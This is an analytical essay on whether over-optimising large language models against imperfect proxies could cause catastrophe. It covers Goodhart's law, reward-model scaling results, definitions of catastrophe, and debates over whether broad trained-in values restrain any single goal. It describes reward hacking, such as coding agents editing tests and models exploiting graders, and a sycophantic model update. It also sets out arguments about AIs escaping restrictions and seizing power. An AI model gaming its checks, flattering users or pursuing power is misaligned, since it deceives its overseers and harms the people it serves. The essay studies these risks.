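# Whether over-optimisation is a realistic source of catastrophic risk from large language models

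## What over-optimisation is and when it would be a catastrophe

Over-optimisation means improving a system's score on an imperfect measure of what people want until the system gets worse at what they want. A school that drills its pupils for one exam may raise both marks and learning for a while, but with more drilling, marks may keep rising while learning falls. AI researchers call what people want the true objective and the imperfect measure the proxy objective. Over-optimisation is common in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, where it usually makes the assistant wordier or more flattering. Some people who work on AI safety fear much greater harm from a capable system that pursues a proxy at the expense of everything else people care about. Others reply that language models have some protection against this, because training on human writing gives them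 so many values that no single one can take over. To judge between these views, readers need some knowledge of how developers train the models and a definition of catastrophe that excludes a merely worse product.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it by adjusting the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. The model continued the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling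 law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

That further training is called post-training. In OpenAI's 2022 recipe for InstructGPT, developers first train the model on about ten thousand examples of requests with good responses. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, in which the language model produces answers, the second network scores them, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

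Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that made this method popular, used 147,000 GPU hours for it, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. The scale has grown since. Lambert writes that by 2026 a single experiment on how such training scales can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, and several developers now train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning before merging their skills into one. This growth matters because post-training creates the pressure towards particular scores, while whatever breadth of values a model has comes largely from pretraining.

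The second network in the InstructGPT recipe is a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Its training usually uses the Bradley-Terry model of preference, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the chance that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded human choices as closely as possible. The single score therefore combines accuracy, tact, safety and everything else the judges weighed.

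The reward model is a proxy for people's choices, which are themselves a proxy for what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that human judges sometimes pick an option that only appears to match their intent. In one early experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as though it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

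Researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved a policy. For each output, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier the trained policy is to produce it than the starting model was, then average over the outputs the trained policy produces. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat means that the trained policy's outputs are, in geometric average, about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the starting model. Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

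Best-of-n sampling optimises a model's output without any training. The model draws n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The resulting KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.8 nats for 16 answers, about 5.9 for 1,000, and about 10 for 60,000. Reinforcement learning produces a far larger KL divergence for a similar gain in score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence cannot be used to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. Some changes raise it without affecting the reward, and a small, well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal while barely raising it. KL divergence measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original, and it should not be taken as a measure of danger.

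### Goodhart's law

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at the proxy on both new and old examples, but the proxy does not fully match the true objective, so performance on the true objective first improves and then declines. Gao and colleagues traced this curve using a large fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true objective.

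The economist Charles Goodhart described the general principle in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why the collapse happens, and how much harm follows depends heavily on the reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms.

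*Regressional* Goodhart is the effect of ordinary noise. Suppose a chatbot draws a hundred answers and shows the one with the top score. That answer scored highest partly because it is good and partly because of luck in the scoring. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally spread, an answer that scores two points above average is, on expectation, one point better than average. Every imperfect measure has this problem. But under those assumptions harder selection still raises true quality, though by less than the score suggests, so the user is no worse off. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the outcome depends critically on how common extreme errors are. Over-optimising can be merely useless, which they call a weak Goodhart's law, or do actual damage, which they call a strong one.

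*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the earlier relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the comparisons used to train a reward model. The reward model then scores length highly, and the policy produces answers longer than any in the comparisons, with extra words that add nothing. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies give very long answers where a short one would have been preferable, and expect this mechanism to account for most of the decline in their own experiments. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, calls this form especially worrying because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Good results under moderate optimisation are therefore weak evidence about what heavy optimisation will produce.

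Length can also mislead for a *causal* reason, even when answers are not unusually long. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but the length doesn't cause the quality. A model that pads its answers makes them longer without making them more informative.

The *adversarial* kind requires a second party whose aims differ from those of whoever set the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category, named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. The equivalent in a language model is a coding agent that is rewarded when its program passes the tests, and edits the tests so that it passes. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy in this way, and warned that the trends they measured might break once models could. Models can now do this. In *Over-Optimization and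 RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture to accompany the textbook, Lambert describes models in current large-scale training that exploit graders, test harnesses and tools without solving the task.

### Where the proxy sits

People who disagree about over-optimisation in language models are often talking about proxies in different places. For example, the developers of a model that handles a company's customer complaints may have trained it against a reward model fitted to customer ratings. The reward model's score shapes the policy during training but is usually not used afterwards, and the finished model need not contain any representation of it.

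A proxy can also be a goal that the model has adopted. Training might produce a model that pursues customers' approval, even in situations unlike any in its training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a deployed system pursues a goal that conflicts with the one its training encoded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) treats the literature on goal misgeneralisation as separate from that on reward hacking, which studies agents that score well on a flawed reward but badly on the true one.

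The proxy may also be in the prompt. Suppose the company writes, in the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, that the number of open complaints must stay below ten. The model may meet this target by closing complaints that nobody has resolved, even though nothing in the network has changed.

Over-optimisation can involve the training score, the goals a model has learned or the instructions in its prompt, and evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the others. A model can pad its answers because padding once scored well, without having any goal concerning scores. It can learn a wrong goal from a faultless score if the two happened to agree in every training situation. And a model with sound values may still follow a careless instruction too literally. Applying evidence from one case to another requires an extra premise, for example that tricks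 learned against automatic graders carry over to targets set by a manager, and that premise has to be tested. Experiments with reward models bear on the training score. The claim that many values hold each other in check is mostly about the goals a model has learned, and applying it to prompts requires a further argument.

### When harm becomes catastrophe

Theoretical work on misspecified objectives usually measures a system against the best possible one. Marklund and colleagues object that a system can fall well short of the best and still do good, so such results don't distinguish a mediocre assistant from a disastrous one. The worst possible outcome is a poor reference point for a different reason. It is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry is about an agent that does damage as a by-product, as people do when they clear a rainforest and harm its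 animals without meaning to. Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points.

The first is baseline value: how well things go, by the designer's standards, if nobody deploys the agent. Performance below this line is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic. Their example is a robot that knocks over a vase. The household would have been better off without the robot that day, but nobody would call the loss a catastrophe. A definition of catastrophe therefore has to specify how far below the baseline an outcome must fall.

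The other end is orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Formally, it is the value of a random sequence of world states that is statistically independent of what people want and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. The present world is far from such a sequence. People have long arranged it to suit themselves and still do, and some of the fit is older than any human effort, such as the air containing the oxygen people need to breathe. The distance from baseline to orthogonal value is roughly how much all of this fit is worth.

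Write B for baseline value, O for orthogonal value and V for the agent's expected performance. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

An agent meets the condition at η = 0 if the outcome is no better than it would have been without the agent, and at η = 1 only if the agent has undone everything. In a small grid world, for example, a human has already moved the state close to a desirable square and, left alone, keeps moving it closer. With Marklund and colleagues' parameters, baseline value is about 7.8 (4.1 from the good starting position and 3.7 from expected improvement) and orthogonal value is exactly 0. An agent that brought the total down to 3.9 would be 0.5-catastrophic.

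The paper acknowledges that no path through a grid would strike anyone as a catastrophe, so it illustrates the idea with the computer game Minecraft. A player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. Filling every cell at random would destroy the city, and so would filling every cell with air. A line of code is enough to describe either of the resulting worlds, but it is too short to specify a park or a handsome building. It is also too short to specify whatever the player most detests, which is why orthogonal value is far above the worst case.

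V is an average over everything the designer is unsure of, so a design with a one-in-ten chance of destroying all the value at stake, and otherwise no effect, is 0.1-catastrophic, just like a design that is certain to destroy a tenth of it. If the other nine cases each brought a gain of one-ninth of the value at stake, the average would return to baseline and the design would count as harmless under the definition. This is a real limitation for a technology as useful as language models, and the size of the worst plausible outcomes deserves attention alongside the average.

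Over-optimisation begins at the peak of the true objective, which may be far above baseline, so a policy whose gold score has started to fall may still be better than the model it started from. The starting model's score does not mark baseline value either, because that model is also a deployed system. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated nearly anything users told it, including one user's feeling of being both "god" and a "prophet". According to Lambert, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards in training. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. This was clearly over-optimisation, and it may have hurt some people badly, but on the scale from baseline to orthogonal value it is near the vase. For an over-optimised language model to move far along that scale, its outputs would have to change a great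 deal of the world, through people or tools, and the changes would have to outlast attempts to reverse them.

### How much optimisation is dangerous

The strongest claims about proxies concern unlimited optimisation. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate a weak version of what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, which holds that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but they reconstruct an argument for it. Human values are hard to state exactly, because ideas such as "happiness" or "being alive" are hard to define formally. In this argument, an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to rearrange its surroundings, because almost anything can serve as a resource. People depend on those surroundings to live, and because they may resist, the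 agent also has a reason to remove them. Restrictions on the agent eventually fail, because it can work through people, build tools or copies of itself, dismantle the restrictions, or do something nobody foresaw.

The law is "weak" in the sense that it is only about the limit, which is not how El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the word. Under the weak law, pursuing any imperfect goal becomes deadly at some amount of optimisation, but that amount may differ from goal to goal and may be more than any real system could apply. *Formalising Catastrophic Goodhart*, a companion series of posts, puts the law informally as "if you optimise an imperfectly aligned goal sufficiently hard, you die", and notes that someone can agree and still doubt that AI is dangerous because they think "sufficiently hard" is out of reach.

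A quantitative version would specify how much optimisation is too much, and how that amount depends on the goal. Whether over-optimisation is a realistic source of catastrophe from language models is a quantitative question: is the amount of optimisation that developers and users will actually apply dangerous for most of the imperfect goals they will set? Neither a theorem about the limit of unbounded optimisation nor a chatbot that becomes tiresome after too much training is enough to answer it. The theorem that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy published in March 2026, on objectives that score only outcomes, should be judged by the same question.

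Two obstacles prevent a numerical answer. The first is that optimisation has no common unit. KL divergence cannot be used to compare even best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning, let alone either of them with an agent that works for days towards a target in its prompt. The second is that simple mathematical models leave out most of what the argument depends on. Kovarik and colleagues list what a model would need in order to inform the debate. It cannot use human concepts as basic ingredients, so a world with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" would be uninformative. Almost everything in it must be open to alteration, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the agent must have at least one way to escape its restrictions. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve, and Kovarik and colleagues raise the possibility that present scientific methods cannot detect the danger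 even if it is real. If they are right, the lack of a rigorous proof of the quantitative claim is only weak evidence against it, and no evidence for it.

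## The argument that many trained-in values keep any one from taking over

Nobody can yet calculate how much optimisation is too much for a given goal, so many people who doubt that over-optimisation could be catastrophic argue from how language models acquire goals. Their "breadth argument" is that a language model has taken in too many human values for any one proxy to dominate. A proxy dominates when a system gives up things its other values would protect to raise that proxy. A small example is the customer-service model that closes unresolved complaints to meet a target.

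Some of the plainest statements of the argument are forum comments written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model. One reader of an essay on why it is hard to align AI with human aims replied that in a model trained on nearly all human writing, "myriad 'utility functions' compete with each other and largely cancel out". A utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes an agent prefers. The reader concluded that over-optimisation is not a realistic source of danger. A commenter on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) starts from a model that already understands how people weigh many things, and asks "where does making it smarter cause it to lose some of those values". The commenter adds that people can see that over-optimising does harm, so a model that learned from them should see it too.

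Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Pretraining teaches a model a wide range of human values and how people balance them.
2. Post-training selects among the values and characters that the model has already learned. It does not install a new goal.
3. The values check one another, so an action that serves one of them at great cost to the rest loses out.
4. Therefore the model does not pursue any proxy at the expense of everything else.

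"Values" can mean values the model knows about in premise 1 and values that guide its behaviour in premise 3. A novelist may know exactly what drives a miser without caring about money. The commenter under Barnett's post nearly concedes this difference, and thinks that training on human feedback only paints "a mask over an inherently amoral simulation". If that is right, the values are part of what the model knows about people, and premise 1 gives no reason to expect them to restrain it.

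Defenders of the breadth argument make three separate claims. The knowledge version is that the model has learned many values and can apply them when asked. The motivation version is that many values motivate its behaviour. The no-maximiser version is that the model does not maximise anything, whether a single value or a mixture. Evidence for one claim does not establish the others.

### Knowing what people value

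Before language models could hold a conversation, many people feared that nobody would be able to describe human values to a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the problem with a wish. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you ask a genie to move her away from its centre. The genie throws her out of the building. You also cared about her health, among many other things, but your wish didn't mention them. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse sets a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

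Barnett argues that GPT-4 showed this part of the problem to be easier than MIRI had suggested. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and anyone could check its answers. Developers could therefore ask a later model how good an outcome is and use the answers as a "human value function". Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes. A year later, Barnett restated the point in terms of behaviour, arguing that language models usually do what the user meant, whereas the older thought experiments imagined an AI that follows its literal goal to the extreme.

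MIRI's researchers replied that an AI can know what people want without caring about it. Rob Bensinger argued in his essay "The genie knows but doesn't care" that a superintelligent system may come to understand exactly what its programmers meant, but that this gives it no reason to drop the flawed goal they wrote. MIRI's 2017 research agenda compares this to people using contraceptives even though they have learned that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. Yudkowsky answered Barnett similarly, distinguishing what an AI prefers from what it can predict. One participant asked in return how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them. This was a fair question, because either kind of model would give fluent moral answers.

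MIRI's reply is correct about over-optimisation, within limits. A coding agent that edits the tests may still be able to explain that its user wanted working code. Knowing what the user wants limits a model's pursuit of a proxy only if something makes the model act on that knowledge. Barnett's proposal would do this by making the model's judgement part of the training signal, but that judgement would then be a proxy too, like a reward model's score.

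### Being moved by many values

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the stronger claim about motivation in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He rejects the assumption that AI models must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and writes that Anthropic's researchers find them far more psychologically complex than that.

Amodei does not conclude that having many values makes models safe. He imagines one model that decides to exterminate humanity because people eat animals, and another that believes it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. In the first case, a model that had learned many other values would be taking a familiar human one to an extreme.

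*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic's alignment researchers, gives the fullest account of how a model could come to be motivated by many values. It argues that to continue a story well, a network has to model what each character wants, as when Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. Pretraining on many such texts produces something like an author who can write a huge range of characters. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

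This account explains why a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary coding requests also begins to express a wish to harm people. According to Marks and colleagues, the training is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways. The wider change does not occur when the training requests openly ask for insecure code, because complying is then merely helpful. Researchers studying GPT-4o found an internal pattern of activity that strongly controls the effect and is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

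These findings support premise 2, but they also reveal a gap in the argument. The author has a broad repertoire, but the user deals with only one character. An author who can write a fair-minded nurse can also write a fanatic, and the size of the repertoire doesn't determine which one post-training will select. A little narrow training can replace the character and the whole balance of its values, and reward hacking might do the same. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable human traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment, and people with those traits usually have many other values as well.

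Marks and colleagues also describe how a system could optimise for a proxy even if all its characters had decent and varied values. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one of them holds the user's attention. None of the characters is trying to increase engagement, so their values don't stop the system as a whole from doing so. Marks and colleagues expect such a mechanism to be crude, to optimise for something developers could predict from the training, and perhaps to fail in unfamiliar settings. It therefore seems more likely to cause a bad product than a catastrophe.

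How well premise 2 holds may depend on the amount of post-training. Neural networks that start from random settings can learn superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so training can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch. For language models, the evidence is mixed. One study found that they struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, which suggests later training mostly draws out existing abilities. Another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect much larger post-training to give goals that belong to no character more opportunities to arise. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they call this an intuitive impression and think the account could become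 much less useful.

Even a model with many real motives might not be safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares treat variety as a reason for alarm. They expect that an AI which wants a great many different things will probably have some "open-ended" want among them, meaning one that no amount of success would satisfy. The AI could then never be fully satisfied and would always have a use for a little more matter and energy.

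The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, answers that wanting more power is only one influence on an AI's decision to seize it. The decision also depends on how content the AI is with the best permitted option, how averse it is to the forbidden acts themselves, and how much it wants to avoid the consequences of a failed attempt. An open-ended want decides the matter only if seizing power has almost no downside for the AI. That could be true of a system with many easy routes to power, but Carlsmith thinks it need not be true of AIs with more moderate abilities, especially if developers limit what they can access. On this view, premise 3 depends on the AI's situation as well as its values. The same mixture of motives might restrain a customer-service agent but not a system that runs a country's infrastructure.

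### How exact the values must be

A mixture of values can be broad and still lack something essential. Yudkowsky thinks that a mind with every human value except boredom might spend eternity "replaying a single highly optimized experience, over and over and over again", and that its future would be worth almost nothing. If he is right, which values a model lacks matters more than how many it has, a point that formal models of omitted values make precise. Still, a language model is unlikely to have missed boredom altogether, given how much people write about it. It is easier to imagine a model that gives some value the wrong weight or learns a slightly different version of it.

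Yudkowsky thinks that such slight differences can be ruinous too. His general thesis, the fragility of value, is that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values leads to a nearly worthless world. Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in an earlier essay, where it relies on extremal Goodhart. Slightly wrong values may agree with the right ones about familiar options, but not across the much larger range that a powerful optimiser searches. The option that scores highest on the wrong values is then no better on average, by the right values, than one picked at random. The outcome would have roughly orthogonal value, in the sense used in the earlier definition of catastrophe.

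Soares relied on this idea in his reply to Barnett. He wrote that the hard part of specifying values is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", not working out that you should call for help when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett answered that GPT-4 could single out such concepts nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares agreed, because he thinks ordinary people cannot do it either, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligent optimiser could use. They disagreed less about GPT-4's moral understanding than about how much optimisation that understanding would have to withstand.

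Carlsmith notes that the fragility argument, taken at face value, also applies to people. Classical utilitarians want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians want the least suffering. They have similar bodies and habits of thought, and they agree about most everyday cases. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a stretch of track and then end in distant towns. If the argument holds without limits, most people would be disastrous rulers of the universe by one another's standards. Carlsmith doubts this, and he notes that the argument still needs to explain when and why two sets of values stop agreeing.

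A related worry is that slightly wrong value systems vastly outnumber right ones, so training will almost certainly produce a wrong one. Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, gives a reason to distrust this kind of counting. He quotes a case that Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope used against a similar argument about deceptive AI, in which a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a limited set of examples. Of all the functions that fit those examples perfectly, the share that would get even half of the other sums right is too small to compute with standard tools. The trained network still gets them right, because training does not pick at random from the functions that fit. The number of wrong value systems is therefore little evidence that training will produce one, though the example does not show that training finds the right values.

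Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning, has also challenged the assumption that a capable agent searches for whatever scores highest by its own values. He begins with a raffle in which you can choose either a book worth 10 or one of several widgets worth 1 each. Your estimate of the book's value is typically off by 1, your estimate of each widget's value is typically off by 4, and you take whichever prize looks best. With ten widgets, you will wrongly choose a widget about 13% of the time, with a hundred about 68%, and with a thousand more than 99%. The more options you consider, the more likely you are to choose one whose value you have badly overestimated.

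A sensible agent can recognise that searching a huge number of plans for the one it rates highest may go wrong, and avoid doing so. Turner cares about his brother, presumably imperfectly, but he would not rate a trillion plans for his brother's life and carry out the top one. He expects that a much more intelligent version of himself would also avoid that procedure, because it would understand how the procedure fails. Turner later called his presentation of this argument somewhat confused, though he still thought the main point should stand. The argument does show that an agent with imperfect values need not cause ruin merely because it is clever.

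With language models, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning also select for high scores, whether or not the model is trying to score well. Even if a model is sensible about its own plans in the way Turner describes, that does not stop the training process from over-optimising the score. Turner's answer is therefore stronger when the proxy is a goal the model has adopted than when it is the training score.

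In Carlsmith's view, how human-like an AI's motives must be to be safe depends on what they are for. He accepts that an AI which pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard would need values that are exactly right, and he thinks current methods cannot provide them. But he wants developers to instead build systems that follow instructions and refuse to lie, resist shutdown or seize power in the process. The motives behind these refusals apply to actions, and they work more like a filter than a quantity to increase. An honest person, for example, rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest sentence possible.

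Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a program that recognises cats. Its idea of a cat may be slightly inhuman, but it can still sort new photographs well. Its errors would matter far more if someone used it to search for the most catlike image possible. A model might similarly value "schmonesty", which is close to honesty and matches it in training and in almost every real case. Carlsmith thinks this could be good enough. Existing models already behave reasonably well in many situations unlike their training, however strange their motives may be.

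Carlsmith is less confident about systems that must also achieve ambitious results. If a company tells an AI to make as much money as it can over ten years without breaking the law, the goal conflicts with the constraint. An AI that will not lie may find another way to mislead. If a ban has too little weight, the AI will override it when enough money is at stake, but an absolute ban might make the AI too timid to be useful, so Carlsmith expects that developers will have to give such constraints a finite weight. He also says that relying on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power "seems extremely dangerous", though he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that it could work. The breadth argument is therefore more plausible for values that rule out actions than for values that the system trades against its target.

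### Whether a language model maximises anything

The no-maximiser version would avoid much of this difficulty, because it matters less whether the quantities are exactly right if nothing in the system pushes any of them to its limit. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure of its count, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model doing this. They write that such models "do not appear to be maximizers of any kind", because the models learned to reason largely by imitating people, who seldom behave this way.

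Turner also argues that reinforcement learning need not make a model seek reward, though people often say it does. In the equations, he points out, the reward roughly controls how strongly each example changes the network. He wrote in March 2024 that he knew of no case in which such training had produced a system that deliberately sought to maximise its reward.

Both positions have conditions that matter more now than when they were written. Salib and Goldstein warn that reinforcement learning on checkable problems resembles the training of AlphaZero, the game-playing program whose strategies people often found alien, and may undo some of the effect of imitation. Turner's essay explicitly excludes systems that developers train to be autonomous agents. A reader asked him about training a model for a very long time on rich tasks, rewarding outcomes, until it learned to pursue specific results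 in all kinds of circumstances. Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", although he did not think it would lead to disaster by default. Developers now train models on tasks much more than they did then, so his concession applies to current practice more than his original claim does.

Some direct evidence comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which examined the choices that language models make across many scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could account for them. No utility function can represent the preferences of a model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because A would need a higher utility than B, B than C, and C than A. A stricter test is whether a model values gambles consistently. If one outcome has a utility of 10 and another has 0, a consistent agent should value an even chance of either as much as a certain outcome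 with a utility of 5.

Mazeika and colleagues found that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They conclude that the models develop value systems their developers did not program, and that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer the models as they become more autonomous.

The finding is about stated preferences, which are a limited guide to conduct. Someone may give consistent answers to a questionnaire about charity and never donate. A less alarming explanation, suggested by the persona selection model, is that a better author writes more consistent characters. Carlsmith, discussing coherence in general, also points out that an agent can have consistent preferences at every moment without pursuing one goal over time. Someone who refuses to lie today, even though refusing will lead them to tell five lies tomorrow, is not minimising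 lies, but their choices today may be entirely consistent.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a model's preferences affect more than its answers about itself. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises to flip a coin and assign a pleasant task if it lands heads, or a harmful one if it lands tails. The text stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across fifty variants, including some with the tasks swapped, while the same model before post-training usually gave each side about an even chance. Post-training had evidently produced preferences that affected text where nobody had asked for the Assistant's view, though this effect is far from a plan to bring about an outcome.

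A model can be coherent and still have many values. A utility function can include honesty, kindness, tidy code and a thousand other things, but it puts them all on one scale, which determines how much of one makes up for a loss of another. Suppose the customer-service model treats one lie as exactly as bad as fifty open complaints. It won't lie to close ten complaints, but it will lie to close a hundred. Its values are varied and consistent, and it is usually honest, but a large enough gain on the target will always outweigh honesty.

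This is why greater coherence weakens the no-maximiser version. A system whose choices all fit one scale in effect picks the highest-ranked option available. Turner's defence requires that it not search for more extreme options. It may still not do so, and *Utility Engineering* does not settle whether more capable models do. The danger depends on how far the system searches and how large a gain on the proxy it can find, and neither can be determined from a list of the model's values.

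### What each version predicts

If the knowledge version is right in the strong form Barnett needs, a language model's judgement of outcomes should stay close to people's judgement even when training pushes hard against it. Models that judge better should allow more optimisation before the true objective starts to fall. Correct answers to moral questions would not be enough to show this, since a model might give them and still rate a cleverly worded bad answer above a good one. If a model can explain that its user would object to an action but takes it anyway, its knowledge of values has failed as a check.

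The motivation version implies that a model will give up some of its score to protect other things. Even under pressure to reach a target, it should accept failure rather than deceive or cause serious damage, and it should refuse more firmly as the damage grows. Narrow training should either leave its other behaviour unchanged or change its character in a recognisable way. The strongest evidence against this version would be a model that remains polite and thoughtful in conversation but sacrifices more and more in its work to raise one number.

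If the no-maximiser version of the argument is right, a model should stop once its result is good enough. It should not use extra time, money or computing power to keep pushing the same measure while sacrificing more and more of everything else, even as developers do more reinforcement learning on tasks. If models instead pursue their targets more relentlessly as they receive more of this training, then Salib and Goldstein's description was accurate for models that mostly imitated people but is a poor guide to later ones.

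## What happens when language models are optimised against a learned reward model

If the knowledge version of the breadth argument is right, better judgement should allow more optimisation before the true objective starts to fall. This is easiest to test with reward models, because researchers can vary how much they optimise against one and see where quality peaks. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the first careful measurements in 2022, and most later work copies their design. In their experiments, the true objective rose and then fell along a predictable curve, even though every policy began as a pretrained language model.

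### A reward model in place of people

To find a peak, researchers need many judgements of quality, and human judgements are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, which came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one, and set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A proxy relates to the gold model roughly as an ordinary reward model relates to people, except that the gold model can score every answer at little cost.

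The policies were GPT-3 models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations of following instructions. Gao and colleagues optimised them against the proxies by best-of-n sampling, with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, and by reinforcement learning. They recorded the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy throughout. They rescaled the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and the gold scores had a standard deviation of one.

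One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten samples, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with 0.23 from the proxy and 0.48 from the gold model. Out of a hundred, it was a sentence about a tornado's swirling air and sharp debris. The proxy scored this at 0.90, but the gold model scored it at −0.34, below the starting policy's average over all prompts. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model scored this slightly above the sponge, so its scores can be wrong too. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

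### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the average gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and R the gain in gold score. For best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score improves at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation reduces that improvement. Their values depend on the proxy and the method, so an α for best-of-n cannot be used for reinforcement learning.

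The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out as the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out as the peak.

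For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats or about 1,400 samples, and returns to zero at d = 5. These values of α and β are chosen for convenience, not measured.

| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
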